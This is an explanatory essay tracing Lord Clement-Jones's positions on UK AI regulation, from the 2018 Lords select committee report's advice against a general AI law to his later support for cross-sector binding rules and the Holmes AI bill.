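# Lord Clement-Jones on AI regulation, from the 2018 Lords report to the call for binding law

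## The 2018 Lords report and why it advised against a general AI law

Tim Clement-Jones, formally Lord Clement-Jones, is a British lawyer and a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament. In 2017 and 2018 he chaired the Lords select committee on artificial intelligence (AI), a group of members that took evidence and published recommendations, which the government had to answer but did not have to follow. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), advised against a general AI law "at this stage" and recommended that existing regulators handle AI, each in its own field. On 29 January 2026, Clement-Jones told the Lords he was "increasingly alarmed" and argued that regulating sector by sector would not be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) is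 the official record of that speech.

The committee hedged its advice in 2018. Clement-Jones appears to have changed position since then, but whether that is so depends largely on what exactly the committee ruled out, for how long, and on what assumptions about the technology.

Outside politics, Clement-Jones has mostly worked as a company lawyer. UK Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones* page lists his posts at London Weekend Television in 1980, then at Grand Metropolitan, the retail group Kingfisher and the global law firm DLA Piper, where he was London managing partner from 2011 to 2016 and has been a consultant since 2018. He became a life peer in 1998. He was already the Liberal Democrats' Lords spokesperson for science, innovation and technology in March 2025, when the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society announced him as its new chair (ALCS, 2025). The society collects money for writers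 when others copy or reuse their work, so its chair has a direct interest in how AI companies treat copyright. Clement-Jones also helped to found the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers that dates from January 2017, according to Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* page. APPG AI (2026) still listed him as co-chair in June 2026, alongside the Labour MP Allison Gardner.

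Clement-Jones had ties to the law firm DLA Piper both when advising against an AI law and when asking for one, so the connection does little to explain the difference. At the committee's first public hearing, on 10 October 2017, every member forgot to declare interests, which the chair acknowledged partway through, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Clement-Jones then named four: the partnership in DLA Piper, the chair of Ombudsman Services, the chair of the council of Queen Mary University of London, and the all-party group. He mentioned the firm again at the start of the January 2026 speech, and on 16 July 2026 he declared an interest as its adviser on AI regulation and policy, as Westminster Brief's *Lord Clement-Jones* page records. It is hard to say how such an interest might influence his position, since a law firm's clients may dislike new rules but the firm gets more work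 when the rules arrive.

### The inquiry

The Lords set up the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with thirteen members, on 29 June 2017. The committee reported receiving 223 written submissions and hearing 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December. Members visited the AI company DeepMind, Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge and the BBC. They also took a training session in programming a neural network, the kind of learning software behind most of the recent progress in AI. The committee published its report on 16 April 2018.

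Most of the 74 conclusions and recommendations at the end of the report do not address whether Parliament should pass an AI law. They cover a growth fund for small companies, visas for skilled workers, retraining, the use of health service data, and large technology companies' control over data. Sixteen of the report's 420 numbered paragraphs deal with regulation itself.

The report is also a collective text. Presenting it to the Lords on 19 November 2018, Clement-Jones, the committee's chair, praised the members' "high degree of unanimity" and recalled "a fair few lively meetings" in which they decided what to make of the evidence (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018). The members had different priorities. In the same debate, the Labour peer Lord Hollick talked about productivity, jobs and the sale of British AI firms to foreign buyers, while the Conservative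 Lord Holmes, who years later introduced his own AI bill, thought public engagement was the key (Hansard, 2018). The report is therefore good evidence of what thirteen people would sign, but to find the chair's own view in 2018 one has to look at what Clement-Jones wrote and said alone.

### What the witnesses wanted

In paragraphs 372 to 387, the Select Committee considered whether the UK needed what it called blanket AI-specific regulation, meaning a single set of legal rules for AI across all sectors, and whether it needed a new regulator. On the first question, some witnesses thought existing law could be enough, some wanted action at once, and some wanted to move cautiously and in stages.

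The case for relying on existing law was that it already covered most of the goods and systems that contain AI. Robert Fisher and six fellow professors and researchers pointed to product rules and liability law. Bradley Love of the Alan Turing Institute, the national research centre for AI, gave faulty products and computer viruses as examples. techUK, a trade body for more than 950 companies, saw the worries about AI as worries about data, which data protection law already covered and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would soon cover more strictly. The Law Society of England and Wales advised waiting because AI was in its infancy and nobody could yet tell where the real gaps in the law were.

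Those who urged caution were more concerned about the harm a bad law might do. Love feared that the burden of AI-specific rules could cancel out the competitive advantage of using AI. Joseph Reger, chief technology officer at Fujitsu, went furthest, arguing that AI needed no regulation because it was a competitive race and the country did better the faster it ran. The law firm Kemp Little said that a detailed statute can be almost obsolete by the time Parliament passes it. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, proposed a staged approach in which the government would first help industry work towards ethical rather than legal frameworks.

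On the other side, the Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action because nobody could guarantee that algorithms already in use were free of bias, and delay let the injustice continue. Sarah Morley and David Lawrence thought the role of corporations in building AI made government rules urgent. The law firm Bristows argued on commercial grounds that regulation might build trust in AI, just as people board aircraft partly because they know aviation is strictly regulated.

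The committee then remarked that few witnesses had given it a clear idea of which specific rule to consider. This probably counted for a lot, because a committee can't recommend urgency without a specific proposal, and most people who wanted a law had not said what should be in it. But the remark concerns the evidence witnesses gave in autumn 2017, and anyone who later proposed a draft would have answered the objection.

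Three of the arguments the committee called "persuasive" came from academics. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law at Queen Mary, said it was "inappropriate and impossible" to design one regime for all AIs. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey warned that if the law covered only "AI" software, some suppliers would stop using the label. Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, preferred to start from existing data protection law and ask what AI added to it. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, he wrote that "knee-jerk legislation" was unlikely to be appropriate and that it would be more useful to look at areas such as health, insurance and finance one by one.

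Reed's argument is strong against a single detailed rulebook that treats a dating site and a surgical robot alike. It is much weaker against cross-sector regulation, in which a few common legal duties apply everywhere in addition to the sector rules. Kemp Little's point about pace is also weaker against this approach, since a short statute of general duties dates more slowly than a technical one. Fishenden's objection applies to both approaches, because any law about AI has to define AI, and the committee had found no widely accepted definition after receiving dozens from its witnesses.

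Much of the evidence against a new AI-specific law came from technology companies and their lawyers, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also saw no need for one. Campaigners disagreed about whether to create a new regulator. Big Brother Watch wanted an independent supervisory body, and so did ORBIT, an observatory for responsible research in computing, which thought a standing regulator could keep up with a volatile technology better than a statute could. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group expected such a body to overlap with many others and wanted existing regulators to learn about AI instead. Witnesses from IBM, Sage and SAP agreed.

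### Paragraph 386

The committee answered in paragraph 386, "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." It said existing sector regulators were best placed to consider how any later regulation would affect their sectors. These regulators each supervise one field or subject, as the Financial Conduct Authority does for finance and the Information Commissioner's Office does for personal data.

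The Lords committee's view was conventional for its time. The Commons Science and Technology Committee had decided in October 2016 that it was too soon for specific rules on AI, and the Royal Society had supported a sector-by-sector approach in April 2017. The Lords committee cited both.

The committee limited its advice to "at this stage", and its sentence about sector regulators allowed for "any subsequent regulation which may be needed". It said the government's new Office for AI needed to find out where, if anywhere, existing regulation fell short, working with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that ministers were then setting up. In paragraph 387, the members admitted that the extra load on existing regulators "may be substantial". They wanted the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, to advise on how to fund these bodies properly, especially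 the Information Commissioner's Office. That office was already stretched, and its head, Elizabeth Denham, had told the committee that preparing for the new data protection law felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car".

In the report's summary, the committee left out the word "blanket", describing "AI-specific regulation" of any kind as "not appropriate at this stage". It also wrote there that regulators must have "adequate resources and powers", while paragraph 387 mentions only resources. The missing word affects how the 2018 position is read, because in paragraph 386 the committee rejected a single general regime for AI and took no view on a limited set of common duties, but on the summary's wording it rejected both for the time being. Paragraph 386 is the formal conclusion and probably deserves more weight, but the members don't seem to have treated the distinction as important,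 and few people in 2018 were proposing the more limited kind of law to them.

The committee was open to compulsion in some cases. It warned in its summary that regulators might have to prohibit opaque technology in significant and sensitive areas of life if companies failed to make their systems intelligible. It also asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, to work out who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

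### The AI code

The committee recommended a voluntary ethical "AI code" for every sector, public and private, instead of a statute. Companies including IBM and Sage were already writing their own principles, but they did not co-ordinate, and there was little sign that anyone checked whether they complied. When members asked Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia how it made sure that its staff followed its principles, he struggled to answer. The entrepreneur Mike Lynch told the committee that voluntary measures could not work because nobody agreed on what was acceptable, and that only law would work.

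Paragraph 417 suggests five principles as a starting point:

1. Developers should build AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over their data, whether they are individuals, families or whole communities.
4. Every citizen should have a right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI, in mind, in feeling and in economic terms.
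5. AI should never have "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

The last of these is an absolute prohibition, which is odd in a voluntary code. The committee did want some outside supervision, and suggested that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, or a similar body, might oversee the organisations that signed up, advise them, and in extreme cases withdraw its seal of approval. The code would have no statutory basis, "at least initially", but in time it "could provide the basis for statutory regulation, if and when" this proved necessary (paragraph 420).

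So from the beginning, the committee saw the code as a first stage that could lead to binding law. It did not say who would decide when to legislate, or by what test.

### Superintelligence

The report contains no comparable route for superintelligence. Unless they stated otherwise, the members used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI, systems that perform specific tasks. They saw "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The footnote to that statement cites only Wooldridge's written evidence.

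The subject had come up in the first session, where Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, was one of three witnesses. In UK Parliament's transcript, committee member Viscount Ridley reads Wooldridge's line about general AI back to him, and Wooldridge replies that such AI is "not in sight at the moment", though not impossible. Another member, the sociologist Lord Giddens, doubted that it could ever come, citing the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument that a program can shuffle symbols correctly without understanding them. Bostrom answered that in older programs the symbol for an apple was connected to nothing, whereas newer ones learn what an apple looks like from thousands of pictures. But he also said that current systems had very little reasoning ability or common sense, and that it was an open question how much the next ten years would change that.

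The members wrote in their summary that they had discussed superintelligent machines and believed the real opportunities and risks of AI to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Elsewhere they reported that researchers complained that alarming talk about superintelligence, a threat "still remote", drew attention away from nearer problems. This view was reasonable given the evidence before them, and it seems to have supported their advice on regulation more than they acknowledged. Sector-by-sector regulation suits tools with a specific use. A health regulator can judge a program that reads chest X-rays, for example, because it knows what the program is for and what harm a wrong answer does. The committee didn't ask whether this approach would also suit a system with no particular sector, since by its own account nobody was close to building one.

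### The chair's own words

Clement-Jones, the committee's chair, repeated its position several times that year. On the day the report was published, he told the trade site AI Business, in *We Don't Think A Special AI Regulator Is The Way Forward* (2018), that companies should be pleased with such a flexible framework. Sector regulators already had the expertise, and the committee wanted them to "have regard" to the five principles when they regulated. He stressed the risk of losing public trust, as had happened with genetically modified food.

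Clement-Jones's November speech followed the government's formal reply, which the UK Government's *AI in the UK* (2018) page dates to 28 June, and he gave ministers a "mixed scorecard". According to Hansard, he criticised the Ministry of Defence most sharply. No other country shared its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which he found "deeply worrying". He kept to the committee's position on regulation. It had not suggested a new body for AI, he told the House, because existing regulators were responsible for seeing that companies behaved ethically. He named four, covering finance, competition, data and communications.

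Clement-Jones also said in the speech that the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", but was not in the "blind optimist camp" either. He had made the remark about Musk at least six months earlier, in May, in SCL's *AI* (2018), an article he wrote for the Society for Computers and Law. The article opens with Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and Stephen Hawking's warning that it could end the human race. In both the article and the speech, however, Clement-Jones said the evidence had led the committee to believe that the risks of AI were avoidable, or that people could reduce their impact.

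## Narrower demands for law, 2018 to 2022

In the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), UK ministers agreed in one short sentence with the committee's advice against a general AI law (paragraph 386). They also promised a ministerial working group to look for areas where regulation had to adapt, and a £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund to help regulators develop new approaches.

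Ministers committed to much less on the measures the committee had wanted in place of a law. The committee had asked for the National Audit Office's advice on whether regulators had enough money, but ministers did not mention the audit office in their answer. They cited the Pioneer Fund and £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but the fund was for new approaches rather than everyday supervision, and the Centre was an advisory body.

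Ministers neither accepted nor rejected the committee's proposal that the Centre draw up the voluntary AI code "with a degree of urgency". They replied that many of the ethical themes were "not inherently new or unique" and that the Centre would choose its projects after a public consultation. Gyimah and James (2018), the two ministers who sent the reply, wrote in their covering letter that the focus was on "policy development at this stage". In November, according to Hansard, Clement-Jones was still asking whether the Centre would have the resources it needed and whether it would deliver a national ethical framework.

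Ministers resisted the committee's recommendations that came closest to compulsion. The committee had called it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The health department objected that many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, which is hard to explain, and that the recommendation could interfere with work already under way. Ministers continued to let companies decide whether to tell customers about their use of AI. The Ministry of Defence kept its definition of an autonomous system. At the end of 2018, nobody in government had agreed to start work on the AI code.

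### Algorithms in the public sector

Some binding law already applied to AI in every sector, because data protection law covers anyone who handles personal data. Ministers described its safeguards in their 2018 reply. If the law required an organisation to make a decision solely by automated means, the organisation had to tell the person affected, who then had 21 days to ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision with human involvement.

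Clement-Jones thought these protections missed most of the important decisions. In a Lords debate on 12 February 2020, he said that few highly significant decisions were fully automated and that software more often supported an official's judgement, for example in detecting child abuse (Parallel Parliament, 2020). He wanted the law to cover those cases too. He said the evidence to his own committee had already made the weakness clear, but in 2018 the committee had welcomed the GDPR because it appeared to answer many of the concerns witnesses had raised about personal data.

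He also cited a *Guardian* investigation, which had found that some 140 of 408 councils were using privately developed "risk assessment" tools, mainly to decide who could claim benefits and how much they should get. Durham police had a system for predicting who would reoffend. Clement-Jones asked for a minister responsible for standards in this area, and for those standards to include mandatory bias testing, audit and a register of the systems in use.

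At that point the Conservative peer Lord Deben interrupted to ask whether the minister should also deal with private companies, such as dating agencies whose algorithms kept Hindus of different castes apart. Clement-Jones accepted the point but saw "a big distinction" between what government could do about its own algorithms and how it should regulate the private sector, and he did not ask the minister to deal with both.

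Clement-Jones had already raised these issues with ministers. In March 2019 he had asked what standards and certification they required for algorithms used in public decisions, and the minister had pointed to the Data Ethics Framework, a set of published principles (Parallel Parliament, 2019). In January 2021 he was still asking what plans they had for regulation (Parallel Parliament, *Essential Services*, 2021).

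### The facial recognition bill

Clement-Jones went further on live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watch-list. On 4 February 2020 he introduced a private member's bill, one without government backing, to stop it. According to UK Parliament's *Automated Facial Recognition Technology (Moratorium and Review) Bill [HL]* (2020), the bill was meant to prohibit the technology in public places and provide for a review of its use. That wording does not single out the police, although their use of it worried him most.

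He had already introduced a bill with the same title and purpose on 30 October 2019, according to Parallel Parliament, but Parliament dissolved a week later for a general election. The 2020 bill got no further than its first reading, a formal stage without debate, and lapsed when the session ended in 2021.

Ministers saw no need for new law. When a colleague asked a question in Clement-Jones's name in October 2019, the government answered that a High Court judgment on South Wales Police had confirmed "a clear and sufficient legal framework" (Parallel Parliament (2019)). In an exchange on 27 January 2020 (Parallel Parliament (2020)), the Home Office minister Baroness Williams relied on the same judgment but acknowledged that an appeal was coming. Clement-Jones said he was "rather baffled", and introduced the second bill eight days later.

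So in February 2020 he wanted Parliament to halt one use of AI and impose checks on public bodies' algorithms, without asking for a general AI law. This was compatible with the 2018 report, which accepted that regulators might have to prohibit opaque systems in sensitive areas of life. But the bill would have put the ban in statute instead of leaving it to a regulator. He also objected to intrusion rather than opacity, since a system that scans every face in a street intrudes on everyone there even if its workings are intelligible.

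The ministers' legal argument failed in August 2020, when the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully. The court based its ruling on the right to privacy, data protection law and the duty on public bodies to consider equality. One could read the case as support for the witnesses of 2017 who thought existing law was enough, because the force had broken three general laws, none of them written for AI.

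On 2 February 2022, Clement-Jones asked the Lords to regret the government's revised Surveillance Camera Code of Practice (Parallel Parliament, 2022). He said that no UK statute mentioned facial recognition and that the code referred to it four times in passing. Each police force could still decide whom to put on a watch-list and when to switch the cameras on.

Lord Anderson of Ipswich, a crossbench peer who had reviewed surveillance powers for the government, agreed that the code was thin but thought the technology was as unstoppable as the steam engine had been. He wanted a "democratic licence to operate" and compared the code unfavourably with the detailed rules and inspection that apply to investigatory powers. Clement-Jones withdrew the motion, according to CCTV User Group's *Lords express regret at lack of guidance in Surveillance Camera Code*. In April he again called for a moratorium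 pending a review, according to Police Professional's *Peer warns over ‘sleepwalking into surveillance society’* (2022). The government eventually moved towards Anderson's position. In Lords questions from 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism*, a minister said that a planned police reform bill was meant to put all aspects of facial recognition within a legal framework.

### The follow-up report of December 2020

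The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence ceased to exist once it had reported, so the Lords Liaison Committee, which reviews the work of such temporary committees, checked on its recommendations. Clement-Jones and several other former members joined the Liaison Committee's hearings. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020) lists five of them at the 14 October session.

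The Liaison Committee published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* on 18 December 2020. Its main message was that the government should stop deciding what the ethics of AI were and work out how to instil them in the way people build and use AI. Companies had by then written many ethical codes, but the committee feared that self-regulation alone would be neither uniform nor enforceable. It asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to publish national standards in two parts, one for developing AI ethically and one for its use by policymakers and businesses.

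The 2020 report kept the 2018 conclusion on legislation. It found that "cross-cutting regulation" could not currently deal with the challenges of AI, according to techUK's summary, and that sector regulators were better placed to find the gaps. Like "at this stage" in 2018, "currently" left open the possibility of legislation later. But the 2020 conclusion was worded more broadly, because "cross-cutting" also covers a short list of common duties, which "blanket" did not.

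In a commentary on the report, the law firm CMS found it unclear what evidence the members had based this on. Witnesses did seem to agree that nobody wanted to rush into an AI law and that the existing framework broadly applied. But the members had also found deficiencies in the law on facial recognition and on social media companies' use of AI. Those findings are hard to reconcile with that answer, though a separate law for each problem could have dealt with them.

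In 2018 Clement-Jones had credited the regulators with the necessary expertise. The Liaison Committee's report now found that some, like the Information Commissioner's Office, had been active in explaining the rules, but that others needed to improve their skills. It wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to have a training course ready by July 2021 to teach other regulators' staff the basics of AI and its risks. Leaving AI to sector regulators only works if they can judge the systems they oversee, and a regulator whose staff need an introductory course seems unlikely to be able to spot gaps in the law.

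Clement-Jones's statement on the report's release did not mention legislation. "The Government must lead the way on making ethical AI a reality," he said in UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). He said society should be ready "to take advantage of AI rather than be taken advantage of by it". He praised ministers for setting up advisory bodies but wanted "more and better coordination", beginning with a Cabinet committee to commission a five-year strategy.

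Ministers replied on 22 February 2021. They would not create the Cabinet committee, but they agreed to write a national strategy. The law firm Slaughter and May titled its commentary on the reply *UK government non-committal on Select Committee’s recommendations regarding AI*.

### The turn to cross-sector rules

The government published its National AI Strategy on 22 September 2021, according to CMS's *National AI Strategy*. It set out a ten-year plan but left the question of regulation open. The options included lifting rules that held back innovation and keeping the sector-based approach, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The UK Government publishes its National AI Strategy*. Ministers were also consulting on whether to reform or remove Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers fully automated decisions and which Clement-Jones had wanted to extend.

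Clement-Jones's earliest published call for cross-sector regulation appears to date from the first months of 2022. In *AI Strategy*, an article for the Foundation for Science and Technology, he complained that nobody could tell whether the government was still committed to regulating by sector. He wrote that the case for "a risk-based form of horizontal regulation", meaning rules that apply across all sectors, was "now irrefutable". He probably wrote the article before May, since he refers to a skills bill that he was calling an Act by the 25th of that month.

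These rules would put into practice shared values such as the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Those principles cover benefit to people and the planet, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, so they overlap a good deal with the five in the committee's AI code. "Risk-based" meant the strictness of a rule would depend on the danger. *Delivering the AI Strategy* (Clement-Jones, 2022), the slides for a talk on 23 February, showed a hierarchy of risk from voluntary regulation to legislation, with codes of conduct and business standards in between. Matching rules to risk answers much of the 2017 objection that one regime could not fit every AI. But the proposal contradicts the Liaison Committee's conclusion from little more than a year earlier.

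His reasoning was partly about trade. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and its rules would apply to British companies that sold into the EU. Clement-Jones wanted the UK to agree common standards with its neighbours for assessing risk and impact, with audit and continuous monitoring for higher-risk uses, so that developers could trade freely. He was by then a consultant to the ad hoc AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In 2020 the committee had been studying, with British participation, whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That work may have influenced him, though in the article he mentions the Council only as one of several international bodies with which the UK should converge.

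He put the case to ministers on 25 May 2022, when the Lords at last debated the Liaison Committee's report. He recalled that in 2018 the committee had thought blanket regulation inappropriate. He then said that "some horizontality" was needed, especially for accountability and transparency. Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022) also records his call for impact standards, risk assessment, audit and monitoring to be "enshrined in regulation". The minister, Lord Parkinson, was considering "cross-cutting principles" but did not commit to putting them into law. He promised a White Paper, which was published in 2023.

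In the same speech Clement-Jones mentioned Gato, a new AI system that could perform 604 different tasks. Gato was an early sign that the 2018 committee's focus on narrow AI might not last. He cited it only to show how fast the field was moving, and did not call for any measures aimed at general systems.

By July his legal argument was more specific. He told the Lords that AI was "a very different animal from previous technology" and that existing equalities and data protection law did not cover everything, especially accountability, transparency and explainability. Many witnesses in 2017 had argued that such laws were enough. According to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022), he still thought the UK might not need to go "full fig" like the EU, but he now wanted "a considerable degree of horizontality".

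He also did not want a new AI regulator. He backed a proposal to give the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum legal status and the power to settle conflicts by directing its members. The regulators for data, competition, communications and finance already worked together in the forum. Parkinson refused, arguing that a statutory body would make it less clear who was accountable and would move more slowly than the informal forum.

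On 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Clement-Jones spoke in a Lords debate on new technology in the justice system. He welcomed the breadth of the report under discussion, then devoted his speech to live facial recognition (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Rules*, 2022).

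## The case for a cross-sector AI law, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out five principles for AI in every sector. AI should be safe and secure, it should be fair, and people should be able to see how it works. Somebody should be accountable for it, and anyone it harms should be able to dispute the outcome and have it put right. Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, without new powers and, at first, without a legal duty to do so. Ministers expected to ask Parliament later for a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but would drop the idea if the framework worked without it. They decided against a new cross-sector regulator, which they thought would bring "complexity and confusion" (quoted in a University of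 Bristol law blog).

The ministers' approach was close to what Clement-Jones's committee had recommended in 2018. The committee had proposed five principles with no statutory force, left AI to existing regulators and asked for no new body. Clement-Jones had said then that regulators should "have regard" to the principles, which is nearly the wording of the duty that ministers were now postponing. But the committee wrote its principles as a code for the organisations that build and use AI, while ministers wrote theirs for regulators to interpret. The committee had also wanted regulators to have adequate powers.

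Clement-Jones attacked the White Paper within weeks. In PoliticsHome's *The long-awaited AI Governance White Paper falls far short*, he called it "toothless exhortation" by sector regulators. They had no leader and no new enforcement powers, and nobody would have to adopt the standards. He accepted much of the government's account of the problem. Ministers described the existing law as a "complex patchwork" and reported that businesses found the lack of cross-cutting rules confusing. He and the ministers disagreed about whether principles without legal force would fix this.

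Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute made a similar point in evidence to a UK parliamentary committee. He read the White Paper as a choice between existing regulators and something new, rather than between sector and cross-sector regulation, because the five principles already applied to every sector.

It is less clear whether Clement-Jones wanted a new regulator. In 2022 he preferred to strengthen the forum where existing regulators met. In the 2023 article he complained of a failure to oversee AI development "with no new regulator", which suggests that he wanted one. By 24 July he complained only of a failure to regulate AI development "where there is no regulator", according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

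### The Holmes bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who had sat on the 2018 committee, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* as a private member's bill on 22 November 2023. Its first clause required ministers to create an AI Authority (UK Parliament). The Authority would make sure that existing regulators took account of AI and did so consistently. It would also look for gaps in their responsibilities and review laws such as those on product safety and consumer protection. Holmes told the Lords that he did not want a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator" (Hansard).

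The second clause copied the White Paper's five principles and added others, such as a requirement that any burden on business be proportionate. Every business that developed, deployed or used AI would have to appoint an AI officer to ensure that the use was safe and unbiased. Anyone training an AI system would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property used, and assure it that they had consent. Suppliers would have to label products that involved AI, and businesses would have to allow audits by accredited auditors. Other clauses provided for public consultation and for "sandboxes", in which firms test new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision.

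Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill* (2023) described the bill as a framework that apparently left important areas to the Secretary of State rather than Parliament. With the approval of both Houses, ministers could rewrite the Authority's functions or dissolve it. The duty to have regard to the principles fell on the Authority alone, so a business or a sector regulator would not break the law simply by ignoring them.

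### The speech of 22 March 2024

Clement-Jones backed the bill at its second reading, the first full debate on it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024), he said that ministers showed "no appreciation that there were gaps between regulators". He was drawing on Lord Young, who had looked in the White Paper for a list of regulators and their remits but found none. In education, Young named a government department, a schools inspectorate, an exams regulator and a body for universities, and asked which of them was looking at AI that marks homework.

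Clement-Jones overstated this, because the White Paper had listed "gap analysis" among the jobs for a new central unit. But a year later, the minister was still promising to do that work.

He also objected that no regulator would lead. Each would interpret the principles for its own sector, and ministers expected the regulators to "somehow join the dots". The central unit would sit inside a government department and have no statutory powers, so it presumably could not have settled a dispute between two regulators that interpreted "fairness" differently.

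Clement-Jones's best argument was about fields with no regulator. Principles that regulators apply do little in those fields, and extra money or coordination for existing regulators doesn't help. He said that the workplace had no effective regulator, and that nobody checked compliance in central or local government. General laws do apply in these places, but in July 2023 he had called their coverage "very patchy". He repeated his 2022 complaint that they left out transparency, explainability and accountability, and added that it was very unclear who was liable when a system failed.

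Clement-Jones said that people would have confidence in AI only if regulation reduced its risks. He had also worried about public trust in 2018, but then he thought a flexible framework would protect it. Ministers agreed in the White Paper that unaddressed risks would undermine trust. Clement-Jones gave no evidence in the speech that people trust a technology more when statute rather than guidance governs it.

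Clement-Jones thought business needed "clarity, certainty and consistency" before it would develop and adopt AI. The feedback in the White Paper supports him, but businesses did not all agree. A questioner at Ostmann's hearing said the trade body techUK was happy with the government's approach. Clement-Jones had cited techUK in 2023 for the more modest view that regulation need not hinder innovation.

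Clement-Jones saw the bill as "a really good start" but wanted something broader. His preferred model had two layers of rules:

- risk-based regulation across all sectors;
- specific regulation in particular sectors, such as financial services.

Both layers would apply to developers and adopters (organisations that use AI). Both would be based on common standards of risk assessment, audit and monitoring. He also wanted the model to provide recourse and redress.

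He credited this approach to an interim report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, but he had set out almost the same combination in the 2023 article, before the committee reported, and had said he hoped the committee would recommend it. The explicit mention of developers and adopters was new. It matters because a rule that covers only adopters regulates AI only at the point of use and does not cover the company that built the system.

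As in 2022, Clement-Jones wanted common standards partly to help exporters. In 2023 he added that developers who wanted to sell internationally would need to meet the EU's requirements and also adopt American risk management standards to avoid liability in the United States. If countries agreed on how to test and audit a system, a developer could sell it in all of them even if their legal obligations differed.

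### The ministers' reply

Viscount Camrose, the minister, answered that regulators could act on AI at once within their existing remits, while a new system would have to start from nothing. According to Hansard, he mentioned more than £100 million for regulators' skills and AI research, including £10 million to help regulators deal with AI. He had asked the main regulators to publish their plans by 30 April. He still expected a statutory duty to have due regard to the principles, but only after a trial period.

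He thought that laws passed too soon could be ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date, as some witnesses had warned in 2017. He rejected the bill's main measures, arguing that the central unit made an AI Authority unnecessary for now, that compulsory AI officers could be a disproportionate burden for most uses, and that nobody had yet shown that labelling technology worked at scale. But he accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on the most capable systems.

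Some of Holmes's Conservative colleagues also had doubts. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, opposed creating an AI Authority and feared that extensive rules would entrench the largest companies. Baroness Moyo supported the bill but worried that the Authority would treat innovation as a secondary aim. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, by contrast, recalled that nineteenth-century courts had sometimes mistakenly made separate rules for separate markets.

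The case for relying on existing regulators is good where a regulator knows its field and has the powers it needs, but weaker where general regulators have to cover everything else. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI policy, counts data protection law and the Equality Act as important protections that already apply across sectors. But it found that the regulators responsible for such laws had "disproportionately broad domains compared to their resourcing", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How to regulate AI without an AI specific law*.

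The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024. At third reading, Camrose said he would rather wait for laws on specific risks than have "blanket legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's record. The 2018 committee had also used the word "blanket", but its former chair, Clement-Jones, supported the bill. Labour, which promised binding rules of its own, welcomed the bill's principles. The bill then fell with the general election. Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists only a first reading, and Holmes (2026) was still asking for a "cross-cutting" law the following February.

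### A rejected job applicant

Holmes asked the Lords where people could go if an AI system wrongly left them off a shortlist. For example, a private company's software might rank several hundred applications for a graduate job and reject most of them before anyone read them. In 2024 a rejected applicant had two main routes, and neither led to a regulator for recruitment.

One legal route was a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010. *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025) gives the example of an Amazon recruitment tool that marked down CVs mentioning "women's" activities. Amazon dropped the tool in 2018. A woman rejected by such a tool could bring a claim if she found out what it had done. The Act gave no such claim to someone the software marked down for an arbitrary reason unrelated to a protected characteristic such as sex or race.

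The other route was data protection law, which Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a minister in the new Labour government, described in December 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, 2024). An applicant can use the safeguards for solely automated decisions that ministers had described in 2018, such as asking for human involvement. They can also complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, which can investigate and impose penalties. These rights apply against private employers as well as public bodies. They are much less useful to an applicant if a recruiter looked at the software's score before deciding, the weakness Clement-Jones had pointed out in 2020.

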